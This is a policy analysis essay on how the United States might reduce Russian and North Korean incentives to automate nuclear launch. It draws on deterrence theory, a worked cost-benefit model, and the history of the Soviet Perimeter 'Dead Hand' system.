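# How Stronger Nuclear Powers Could Reduce Weaker States' Incentives to Automate Nuclear Launch

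## What automated nuclear launch is and what a stronger power can change

Automated nuclear launch is an arrangement in which a machine, once switched on, can fire nuclear weapons with no further human decision. No public evidence shows that any country has built one, though the Soviet Union came close during the Cold War with Perimeter, which left the last step to officers in a bunker. The idea appeals because a leader who may die in the first minutes of a war needs a way to guarantee retaliation without being alive to order it. Every way of doing this moves the decision further from the leader, first to other people and eventually to equipment, and each move makes it easier for the weapons to be launched when nobody in charge wanted that.

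The United States and its allies would be the likely victims of such a mistake by Russia or North Korea. They also own many of the weapons that Russian and North Korean leaders fear, so they could make automation less tempting if they were willing to give up some of the forces and plans that cause this fear.

### Basic terms

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state decides on nuclear use, orders it and carries it out. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) describes five parts of this work in American doctrine: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces after a decision. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for these tasks. Machines have done some of the work since the 1960s (Horowitz, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future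 of Strategic Stability*, 2026). Automated launch differs because the machine takes over the decision itself.

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. When two rivals both have one, and both know it, neither gains by striking first. Strategists call this mutually assured destruction, and *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) partly credits it for the relative peace between nuclear powers in the twentieth century.

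To retaliate, a state needs surviving weapons and someone able to order their use, and an attacker can target either. Counterforce means targeting an adversary's nuclear weapons and the systems that direct them. Decapitation means trying to kill a state's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Counterforce is difficult mostly because the attacker has to find mobile missiles and submarines and track them until a weapon arrives. This is why Horowitz and colleagues pay so much attention to software that might find them by sifting sensor data. Both kinds of attack can serve damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an adversary's nuclear weapons could do, by destroying them before launch or intercepting them afterward.

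Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an incoming attack and before it lands. A leader who waits may lose many of the country's best weapons to a handful of the enemy's, because one missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, as Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Russia and the United States have for decades given this as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert. A missile takes roughly half an hour to cross between continents. China's new warning satellites can reportedly detect one within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes, according to Pentagon figures that Kristensen and Korda cite. Everything else, from confirming the alarm to sending the order, has to happen in the time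 that remains.

### From harder bunkers to a machine

A government that fears decapitation can start by building deeper bunkers, airborne command posts and spare radio links, so that at least one route from the leader to the missiles survives. The American system uses ground, air, sea, space and cyber links for this reason. These measures leave the launch decision with the same people, but they cannot guarantee that the leader survives, and very few people may be able to authorise a launch. In Russia, only three people appear to hold the briefcases that can authorise nuclear use: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026). An order from Vladimir Putin also needs the signature of one of the other two.

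Launch on warning addresses the same fear by having the leader order retaliation before the incoming warheads arrive. It works only if the leader can be reached and convinced within minutes that the attack is real, and it makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

Pre-delegation gives subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons if set conditions are met. President Eisenhower approved it for some American commanders in the 1950s. With pre-delegation, an attacker gains much less by killing the leader, because subordinates may still fire. But they may also fire when they should not. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, note the risk that rogue officers would act on their own.

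A conditional delegation system is meant to provide the benefit without that standing risk. The system gives officers launch authority only when sensors and communications links indicate both an attack and the loss of the leadership. Perimeter is the known example, although accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

Automated launch also removes the officers, and with them the chance that someone will doubt the equipment. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If a launch system had been acting on that alarm alone, no officer would have been there to question it. The risk depends heavily on the trigger, since a system that waits for nuclear explosions on its own soil would not have fired that night. No country is publicly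 known to have automated launch to this extent, though North Korea's case is unclear. Its 2022 law provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, but outsiders do not know whether that means officers with standing orders or a machine.

The machine need not involve modern artificial intelligence (AI). A rule-based system follows if-then instructions that people wrote, so its designers can inspect each step, but it handles situations they did not foresee badly. A machine-learning system infers patterns from data. Because there is little data on nuclear attacks, engineers would have to train it largely on simulations. They also might not be able to tell why it reached a given answer.

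Experts disagree somewhat about how much AI nuclear command systems already use. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into them. Kristensen and Korda (2026) write that machine learning clearly now contributes to the development and operation of many such systems, though they assume it helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring and has no role in launch authority. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI at the Pentagon are "clearly taking a back seat" to intelligence analysis, planning and office work. Secrecy limits all of these judgements, but nobody has identified a government that is about to automate the launch decision. The case for acting now rests on what a badly frightened government might do later.

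### Why Russia and North Korea count as weaker

Russia has about as many nuclear warheads as the United States, or slightly more, by these estimates. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia had about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile in March 2026, including some 1,796 deployed strategic (long-range) weapons. The head of US Strategic Command gave a slightly higher total that month, approximately 4,600. SIPRI's figures imply a US military stockpile of about 3,700, and Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) puts the US deployed force at around 1,770.

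Russia's conventional forces are inferior, and its leaders have long believed that American missile defences will one day undercut their ability to retaliate. They fear an attack in which accurate conventional weapons destroy launchers and command posts, and interceptors stop whatever Russia manages to fire. Under Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, the conditions for nuclear use include attacks on infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. The war in Ukraine has probably made these fears worse. Russian conventional weapons have performed unevenly there, and in 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones to cut Russia's strategic bomber fleet from around 67 aircraft to about 60.

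North Korea is weaker on every count. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) gives an estimate of 60–100 weapons as of July 2026, with capacity to make material for another 7–18 a year. Kristensen and Korda put the number of assembled warheads at around 60 in January, with enough material for at least 90, so part of the 60–100 range may reflect the difference between bombs that exist and bombs North Korea could build. If North Korea has 60–100 weapons, the American stockpile holds roughly 37 to 62 warheads for each one.

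North Korea's arsenal also depends on one man, Kim Jong Un. Cole (2026) reports in *North Korea drops new constitution* that the constitution published in November 2026 strengthens his authority over the nuclear forces. The more a nuclear force depends on one person, the more an enemy might hope to gain by killing that person, and the stronger the state's reason to arrange a substitute in advance.

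### What the stronger power could offer

Foreign threats are only one reason a state might automate nuclear launch. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation becomes more attractive as a country comes to doubt that it could retaliate by other means, and Washington can influence that doubt. But they also note that a regime worried about a coup might automate to keep control among a few trusted people, and Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader might automate to make nuclear threats more believable. American restraint would do nothing about the risk of a coup, and it would probably do little to dissuade a leader who wanted automation for blackmail.

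A state that doubts its second-strike capability may diversify its forces or move to launch on warning instead of automating launch, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed torpedo, and announced tests of both in October 2025. North Korea is building more bombs. This makes the effect of restraint hard to measure, because a state that never automates launch might not have done so even without that restraint.

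Some steps concern weapons and war plans. Under counterforce restraint, the United States would limit the forces and tracking systems best able to destroy Russian or North Korean launchers. Renouncing decapitation would mean giving up plans to attack the other side's leaders, including South Korea's plan for conventional strikes on the North's leadership after a nuclear attack. Limits on missile defence would leave the weaker state confident that some of its retaliation would get through, and could mean scaling back Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned defence system. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives the system's estimated cost as $1.2 trillion.

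Other steps involve statements, contacts and rules. Reassurance means using words or acts to convince an adversary that it will not be attacked if it does not attack. Hotlines let leaders ask about an alarm before they act on it. Talks could secure something in return for restraint that would otherwise be one-sided. A shared rule of human control would commit each side to leaving the launch decision to a person. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to this principle in November 2024, but Russia has not, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. The United States could also announce in advance that it will penalize any state that automates nuclear launch, even one that does so out of fear.

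A weaker state could check some of these changes more easily than others. It can count the stronger power's silos, and perhaps its interceptors, but it cannot see the software used to track its own submarines. Horowitz and colleagues think AI is more likely to be seen as improving counterforce than to actually improve it, and that perception would be enough to cause alarm. A promise not to kill the weaker state's leader is easy to make and easy to break.

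### The conflict with damage limitation

The forces that frighten a weaker state are mostly the ones that would save American and allied lives if war came anyway. Suppose an attack destroyed nine in ten of North Korea's weapons before launch. Between six and ten would survive, and missile defences might stop some of those. The same success rate against Russia's deployed strategic warheads would leave about 180, still enough for a catastrophe. The United States may therefore give up little protection by holding back against Russia but a great deal by holding back against North Korea, which has the better reason to be afraid.

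American restraint that reassured North Korea could worry South Korea. In Han's reading, North Korea aims its long-range missiles at the United States to complicate and delay any American decision to intervene in a war on the peninsula. The United States would have less reason to hesitate if it could destroy or intercept most of those missiles.

However, pursuing damage limitation may partly defeat itself. An attacker gains much less from killing the leader if a machine then fires every surviving weapon. And if American capabilities push a government to automate, Americans and their allies face the risk that a faulty sensor or badly written rule will trigger a launch for as long as the system is switched on. Damage limitation could therefore save lives in a war that may never happen, while creating a risk of accidental launch even in peacetime.

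## What theory predicts about fear, restraint and automation

A government wants its nuclear weapons to always fire when the leader orders it and never fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between these demands the always/never problem, as Narang (2020) recounts. Scott Sagan, who studied the safety record of nuclear organisations, judged it effectively impossible to meet both demands in full.

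Codes, locks and rules that require several people to agree all help prevent accidental or unauthorized launch, but each gives an attacker one more thing to destroy before retaliation can happen. Pre-delegation makes retaliation more certain, but it also allows more people to start a war by mistake. Automated launch goes as far as a state can toward ensuring retaliation, and it most increases the risk of a launch that no one intended.

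How tightly a government controls its nuclear weapons depends largely on what it fears. Some states cannot risk a force that would "fail impotent", in Narang's phrase, meaning that the weapons would go unfired when most needed. Such a state may keep tight control in peacetime and loosen it as a crisis deepens. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, describes how this can lead to a nuclear war that neither side chose. If lower-level commanders can fire early in a crisis, nuclear use becomes more likely even when neither side has crossed the other's declared red line. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, links vulnerable command systems to the risky steps states may take in a crisis to protect their arsenals.

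Warning systems involve the same trade-off. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that American officials worried mostly about false positives (alarms with no attack), while Chinese officials worried more about false negatives (missed attacks), because they doubted that their sensors would catch a fast, stealthy strike. China's satellites have improved since then, but Su and colleagues still list the fear of missing an attack among the factors that could push states to adopt AI in warning systems faster and more widely.

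### Why an insecure state accepts more risk

The argument that fear leads to automation starts from automation's faults. Complex software has bugs, and it can act before anyone can correct it. In 2007, without any attack, a software fault disabled navigation and some communications on eight American F-22 fighters as they crossed the International Date Line.

According to Horowitz and colleagues, a state that is confident of its second strike has little reason to introduce faults like these into its nuclear forces. A state that expects to lose its leaders or its launchers will accept more risk. It might automate early warning to react faster, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft that can stay out longer, let software choose some targets, or move toward automated launch. Horowitz and colleagues do not predict that such a state will do all of these at once. They expect most nuclear states to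 leave warning and command roughly as automated as they already are, except those that use machines to help people catch false alarms and those that fear for their second strike.

This is a claim about tendencies, and with no confirmed automated launch system to study, there is not much evidence to test it on.

Human officers make mistakes too. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. People made the final decision to fire both times, but they trusted the output of their automated radar. The added risk of automating launch is therefore the chance of a mistaken launch beyond the chance that already exists with officers in charge. The more those officers defer to their screens, the smaller that added risk will look to a government thinking of removing them.

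### A worked example

A small model makes the argument easier to check. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. They represent what the weaker state's leader believes, regardless of what Washington intends.

Suppose the leader considers a nuclear attack on the country and a false launch equally terrible, since a false launch would bring retaliation. Let H be the yearly chance of being attacked if people keep control of launch, M the yearly chance if a machine has control, and F the extra yearly chance of a false launch that the machine adds. M is lower than H because an attacker gains less by killing a leader whose weapons will fire anyway. The leader automates if

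H − M > F

If H is 1.0%, M is 0.4% and F is 0.2%, automation cuts the annual chance of attack by 0.6 percentage points and adds 0.2 points of accident risk, so the leader automates. Over thirty years, that accident risk adds up to nearly 6%.

If the United States renounces the attacks this leader fears most and H falls to 0.5%, the leader gains only 0.1 points from automation. That is less than the leader loses by automating, so the leader keeps people in charge.

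That assumes the leader believes the pledge. If the leader puts the chance that the Americans are sincere at *p*, the expected value of H is 1.0 − 0.5*p*, and automation saves 0.6 − 0.5*p*. That saving drops to 0.2 only when *p* reaches 80%, so a leader who is 60% sure the Americans are sincere will still automate.

Finally, suppose an automated arsenal would also help the leader extract concessions from other countries, and the leader values this as much as a 0.15-point cut in the risk of attack. Automation is then worth 0.25 points even when the leader fully believes the pledge, so the leader again chooses to automate.

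| Case | H (%) | M (%) | Coercive benefit (points) | Total gain from automating (points) | Choice when F is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | Automates |
| Restraint, fully believed | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | Keeps human control |
| Restraint, believed at 60% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | Automates |
| General easing of tension | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | Automates |
| Restraint, fully believed, with a coercive motive | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Automates |

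The row on easing tension has the least obvious result. If better relations halve the chance of attack whether or not the state automates, the leader is much safer, but the benefits of automating still outweigh the drawbacks. With these numbers, general tension would have to fall by more than two-thirds to change the decision. To prevent automation, restraint has to reduce the difference that automation makes.

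Renouncing decapitation strikes should be fairly effective at reducing a weaker state's incentive to automate retaliation, because the machine is designed to retaliate if the leader is killed. A machine that waits for nuclear explosions cannot fire missiles that those explosions have destroyed, so it does little for a state that mainly fears losing its launchers. That state needs to launch faster or have more launchers. Limits on counterforce strikes may therefore do more to discourage launch on warning, including an automated version of it, than to discourage a machine that retaliates after a leader's death.

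The more a pledge would reduce H, the less confident the leader needs to be that it will be kept. A pledge that would cut H to 0.4% needs only about 67% confidence, while one that would leave H above 0.6% fails even if the leader fully believes it. But the more a stronger power promises to give up, the harder its promise may be to believe.

A real government has more options than the two in the model. With the machine on, this leader still faces a combined yearly risk of 0.6%. Mobile launchers or spare command posts would be a better choice if they brought H below that figure without making accidents more likely. The result also depends on the assumption that a false launch and an attack are equally bad. A leader who thought a false launch more than three times as bad as an attack would reject the machine even without American restraint, while one who expected to die in the opening minutes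 of an attack might favor it.

### Why the weaker state may not believe a promise

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains why even a stronger power that means no harm has trouble convincing others of this. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, which he calls the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping and saw that navy as defensive. The Germans saw a threat because the same ships could seize their trade and colonies. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article on Jervis's work, describes the resulting "spiral model", in which states that want only security can still drive each other into competition.

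The spiral gets worse when officials assume that everyone can see their good intentions. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO, in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any country that felt threatened by the treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody chases them. By that reasoning, Russian complaints about American missile defences would show only that Russia was planning something, not that it feared for its ability to retaliate.

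Intentions can also change. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, and in the United States a successor may take office within four years. Even a leader who makes a promise may later have good reason to break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* uses it to explain how two governments can fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer to fighting, because at least one of them would have an incentive to break the terms. An American president could sincerely promise not to target North Korea's leaders, but Kim Jong Un can foresee that in a war the same president might think killing them would save Seoul.

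Powell (2006) extends Fearon's argument and finds that both preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks can occur because large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power make bargains collapse. New tracking technology could produce such a shift. The United States gives up little by promising to leave mobile missiles alone while it cannot find them, but the promise becomes much more tempting to break once it can.

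A government can make a signal of its intentions more believable by attaching a cost to it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways. Leaders can tie their hands, for instance with public commitments that domestic audiences would punish them for breaking, or sink costs by doing something expensive at the start, such as mobilising troops. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds costs that fall due in instalments and costs that the sender can later reduce. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low.

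Both scholars were writing about signals in general, and their ideas are hard to apply to reassuring an enemy about its leaders' lives. A treaty would tie a president's hands only if Americans would punish the president for breaking it, and it is hard to imagine many voters objecting to an enemy leader's death during a nuclear war. Dismantling interceptors is more persuasive because it gives up defenses immediately and rebuilding them takes time. A plan to kill leaders offers little to dismantle, since it relies on ordinary conventional aircraft and missiles that the United States and South Korea would keep for other reasons.

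The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* describes a security "trilemma", in which one state buys weapons to counter a second and thereby alarms a third. Interceptors meant for North Korean missiles worry Russia, and forces that Washington keeps for a war with China could also strike North Korea. The Academy adds that rivals tend to assume the worst even about measures that help nuclear forces survive. If North Korea scattered its missiles to protect them, American analysts might think it was preparing to launch them.

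### Assurances as half of a threat

The United States could do all of this and still make threats. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argues that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" stops an intruder only if the intruder also believes that standing still is safe. Without that assurance, a threat can backfire, because an enemy who thinks an attack is coming anyway has more reason to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner. In an earlier chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling writes that the prospect of certain death "may stun him, but it gives him no choice."

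A deterrent threat carries a promise not to attack if the other side holds back, and that promise usually becomes a little more believable each day that the other side holds back and is not attacked. Assurances are harder to give with what Schelling calls compellence, which means threatening someone to make them do something, because a state that makes one concession has no proof that it won't face a demand for another. A demand that North Korea disarm has this problem, since Kim would have to give up his protection before he could find out whether the promise would be kept.

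Pauly argues in *The Art of Coercion* that the more credible a threat becomes, the less credible is the promise not to carry it out if the target complies. He uses this "assurance dilemma" to explain why strong states get their way through coercion only about a third of the time, and illustrates it with efforts to stop the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) writes that scholars have often overlooked the problem, partly because they assume that the assurance comes automatically.

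South Korea's plan to strike North Korea's leadership after a nuclear attack could give Kim Jong Un more reason to automate nuclear launch. The threat deters only if South Korean forces can find and kill the leaders on short notice, but forces that capable could also do so before any nuclear attack. Each successful exercise strengthens the threat but makes it harder for Kim to trust that South Korea would strike only in retaliation, which increases his interest in a system that could launch without his order.

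### When the motive is coercion

So far, the weaker state's motive has been defensive, to avoid being attacked. It might also have a coercive motive, to frighten others into concessions they would otherwise refuse. In 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." His colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling, who tells the story, suspected that Khrushchev might not yet have had missiles able to reach Washington.

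Starting a nuclear war over Berlin would have been suicidal, so the other side could reasonably expect Khrushchev to back down. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces to Schelling the idea that a state makes a commitment more credible by making it hard or impossible to back out. Schwartz and Horowitz apply this idea to machines. A computer will carry out a suicidal threat if it is programmed to, so an automated threat should be more believable than one that a person must still decide to carry out. In their view, the target only has to think there is some chance that the system is on. Their experiments on British politicians and members of the public partly supported this argument.

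Horowitz and colleagues were more doubtful in 2019. They compared automation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. But automation consists of software, which is hard to show to an opponent. A state might therefore give up its own freedom to swerve without being able to convince the other side that it has, and so gain nothing.

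Outsiders could learn something about a government's motive from the trigger it chose. A system that launches only after nuclear explosions have occurred and the country's leaders are dead suits a defensive purpose, while one that launches when foreign aircraft arrive to defend a country the state has just invaded suits coercion. Some cases would fall in between, because a state with a weak army might threaten nuclear use only to keep a conventional war small.

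In the worked example, a leader who gains a coercive benefit of more than 0.2 points will automate even without any fear of attack, so reassurance will not help. With a smaller benefit, deeper restraint could still work, but it would have to go further than if fear were the only motive. At 0.15 points, H would have to fall below 0.45%. Against a government that mainly wants leverage, the United States would do better to refuse concessions, so that automation brings no leverage, or to penalize automation.

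### The case against restraint

Jervis also describes the risks of reassurance. American analysts in the late 1950s and early 1960s argued that both sides would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, since a less vulnerable rival has less reason to act rashly. Jervis accepts the logic but adds that a safer rival is harder to coerce and may use its safety as a shield for hostile acts. People who take the security dilemma seriously are also more likely to mistake an aggressor for a frightened state. British leaders made this mistake with Hitler, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War.

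Restraint may also invite extortion. Jervis warns that if one side plainly needs cooperation, the other can threaten to stop cooperating unless it gets more in return. A government with no plan to automate could hint that it had one in order to draw offers of concessions.

Defenders of restraint can reasonably reply that the promises at issue are narrow. The United States could promise not to try to kill Kim and still defend South Korea with everything else it has, so an invasion would still fail. The leverage it gave up would also be weak, because an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has little reason to comply. A nuclear arsenal may also protect an aggressor less than it seems to. Schwartz and Horowitz report that the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states with anything beyond self-defence. When Pakistan sent troops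 into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, hoping that its arsenal would make India accept the result, India fought. But the example also supports critics of restraint, since Pakistan did start the war.

Jervis recommends inspection and a series of small exchanges instead of one large one, so that each side loses little if the other cheats. Inspectors cannot easily confirm that an automated launch program does not exist, so Washington would have to take its steps in return for something it could observe. This requirement would also reduce what a state could gain by bluffing.

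The reply is more convincing for Russia than for North Korea. Russia already has its shield, as the war in Ukraine has shown, so a promise to spare its leaders would add little. North Korea's shield is still developing, and American restraint could strengthen it noticeably. Suppose, again only for illustration, that restraint removed a 0.2% yearly chance of a false launch, and that a conventional war in Korea would be a tenth as bad as such a launch. Leaving damage limitation aside, restraint would do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of that war by more than two percentage points. We cannot tell from theory how much bolder Kim would become if he were safer.

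## The Soviet case and the origins of Perimeter

The Soviet Union is the best-documented example of a nuclear power that prepared to retaliate even if its leaders could not give the order. It developed Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, while the United States was planning attacks on Soviet command posts and building missiles accurate enough to destroy them. The two countries later scrapped some of the weapons that had most alarmed Soviet leaders, but Russia reportedly kept Perimeter.

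### What Soviet leaders were afraid of

American guidance from 1974 already listed Soviet political and military leaders as targets, according to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012). Presidential Directive 59, which Carter signed in July 1980, put more emphasis on the systems that controlled Soviet military forces. If the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons, American planners were to aim most of the first response at those forces and systems. They also had to prepare attacks on the political leadership, and a president could order these attacks at once or hold them back until later in the war.

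Newspapers reported the top-secret directive nine days after Carter signed it. Jeremy Stone, who directed the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left to end the war if the United States destroyed the Soviet command centres. Marshall Shulman, the secretary of state's top adviser on Soviet affairs, warned that the reported focus on leaders could "only increase Soviet perceptions of vulnerability." The White House had cut the State Department out of the drafting, and Shulman still had not seen the text. In October 1981, Ronald Reagan replaced the directive with National Security Decision Directive 13, which took much the same approach.

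American missiles were also becoming more accurate. A. S. Kalashnikov, a Soviet missile specialist, estimated that the best American land-based missiles would land within 1.2 kilometres of their targets in 1970 and within 250 metres by 1985. Submarine-launched missiles remained less accurate until the Trident II entered service in 1990. The Trident II came too late to explain why the Soviets built Perimeter, but it may help explain why Russia kept it.

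Analysts had modeled in detail what a counterforce attack might achieve. Leitenberg (2026) surveys more than 40 models of an exchange in which the superpowers fire at each other's nuclear forces. Soviet experts knew about this kind of work. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), a Pentagon-funded collection of interviews with Soviet officers, officials and engineers, the missile designer Viktor Surikov said American analysts had concluded that the United States would suffer far less damage if it struck first. Hines acknowledged that they had done such analysis.

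NATO began deploying the Pershing II missile in West Germany in late 1983, partly in response to Soviet SS-20 missiles. The United States officially gave the Pershing II's range as about 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet planners assumed it could reach the city in less than ten minutes. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on strategic weapons, told Hines and colleagues that the Pershings could only have been meant for the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. Kalashnikov disagreed, saying that NATO's medium-range missiles did not threaten the Soviet Union.

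The short flight time mattered because the Soviets planned to respond to an attack before the warheads landed. In the same interview, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles, said that satellites would detect an intercontinental attack about 30 minutes before impact and radar would confirm it about 14 minutes before. He said an order took 13 seconds to get from Moscow to the launch sites. The leaders could therefore spend more than ten minutes deciding and still launch in time. If a Pershing II could reach Moscow as quickly as they feared, they would have had almost no time to decide.

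### How Perimeter worked

Russia has never published a full description of Perimeter. Blair (1993), a former American missile launch officer, gave one of the first public accounts in a newspaper article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. He interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed important details. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter from a book on Russia's arsenal, explains how Perimeter fits into the wider command system.

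Perimeter is normally off, and someone in authority has to switch it on, most likely in a crisis. In the chapter's account, the supreme commander does this by giving advance permission for retaliation. In Blair's account, the General Staff, the military's central command, does it by sending a radio station near Moscow part of the code that unlocks the missiles.

Once Perimeter is on, sensors monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as ground tremors, flashes of light, radiation and sudden changes in air pressure. The system also checks whether its communication link to the leadership still works. If it does, the leaders can presumably still decide for themselves.

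If the sensors detect explosions and the link is dead, authority passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. In *The Dead Hand*, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, the journalist David Hoffman writes that the officers sit inside hardened concrete globes and "could launch the command rockets" once all the conditions are met. Hoffman's wording suggests that they could also refuse. But in Blair's description the team only has to "carry out certain mechanical procedures", which leaves much less room for judgement.

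Command rockets carry radio transmitters. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, they fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes and broadcast the launch order and codes. Missiles in silos can then fire without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers can probably receive the signal too.

The officers in the bunker are therefore the last people who can stop the launch of the land-based missiles. In an ordinary launch, crews across the country would have to act on the order, and some might hesitate, but Perimeter bypasses them.

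The Soviets tested the whole chain on 13 November 1984. American intelligence watched but at first noticed nothing unusual. Blair writes that the General Staff activated the radio station from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. The two launches were 40 minutes apart.

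### The automatic version

Soviet engineers also designed a version without the officers. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes the original plan, in which the leader could activate Perimeter at the first warning of an attack. The command rockets would then launch on their own unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. The leader could cancel after a false alarm, but the launch would go ahead if the leader was dead. The planners rejected this design because they worried they might not be able to stop the process once it had begun.

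Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed an automatic trigger that used seismic, light and radiation sensors. He said that Iurii Mozzhorin, the director of his institute, and Oleg Baklanov, the party official in charge of military industry, approved the concept, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Hines inferred that Akhromeev did so after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984. If that is right, the Soviet military rejected automated launch when Pershing IIs were already in West Germany.

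General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on nuclear strategy, also said that the Soviets had rejected the idea. He told Hines and colleagues that an automatic system could start a nuclear war by accident. He also thought it had become less necessary, because better warning systems gave leaders more time to consult one another and the Soviet Union had mobile missiles and submarines that an enemy could hardly destroy. By his account, a tenth of the original arsenal would have been enough to do unacceptable damage.

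According to Surikov, General Korobushin had persuaded Akhromeev to reject the automatic trigger. But in December 1992 Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that Russia had a working system that would fire all of its surviving missiles without human action, even if every leader and command centre was gone. He said the system was switched off and that Russia would activate it only in a crisis.

Surikov is the more believable of the two on this point, because an engineer has little reason to claim falsely that his superiors rejected his design. Korobushin was speaking to a Pentagon contractor and had just said that Presidential Directive 59 "would have been futile", so he had a reason to make the system sound unstoppable. He may also have been describing the ordinary Perimeter system and left out the officers in the bunker. Danilevich's account is similarly ambiguous. He described a Soviet rocket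 that launched once ground tremors showed that a massive strike had landed, but did not say whether a person had to give the order.

Scholars still disagree about whether the automatic trigger became operational. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) notes that the historian Steven Zaloga believes it did. On balance, the testimony suggests that the system kept people in the bunker, but nobody outside Russia has been able to inspect it.

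The evidence is also weaker than the number of accounts suggests. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* draws on Blair's later work and on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the command system, so it does not independently confirm their accounts. The records of the Korobushin and Surikov interviews are summaries written from notes. Hines and colleagues generally tried to question people separately so that they would not influence each other, but Kataev, who also said that the automatic system existed, was present at Korobushin's interview. The Independent reported that when Blair published his account in 1993, other specialists thought it unlikely but possible.

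### Why the Soviets built it

Fear of decapitation was clearly one reason the Soviet Union built Perimeter. Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear it in earnest in the late 1970s, as NATO was preparing to deploy the Pershing II. Korobushin brought up the Dead Hand when an interviewer asked him how Directive 59 had affected the General Staff. Burr and Savranskaya report that almost all the Soviet interviewees thought the United States was preparing for a first strike.

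But work on Perimeter began long before 1980, so neither the directive nor the Pershing II can explain its origin. By Kataev's account, engineers began designing the command rockets in the mid-1960s, and the rockets were in service by the mid-to-late 1970s. Korobushin said that the Soviets developed their system in 1977. The events of 1980 and 1983 may still have made the Soviet military more determined to finish and test Perimeter.

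The Soviets were also copying the United States. The Americans already had the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which used rockets to broadcast launch orders, and Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that "we built the same type of system." The United States also had pre-delegation, which in Blair's view did much the same job with "less technical gadgetry".

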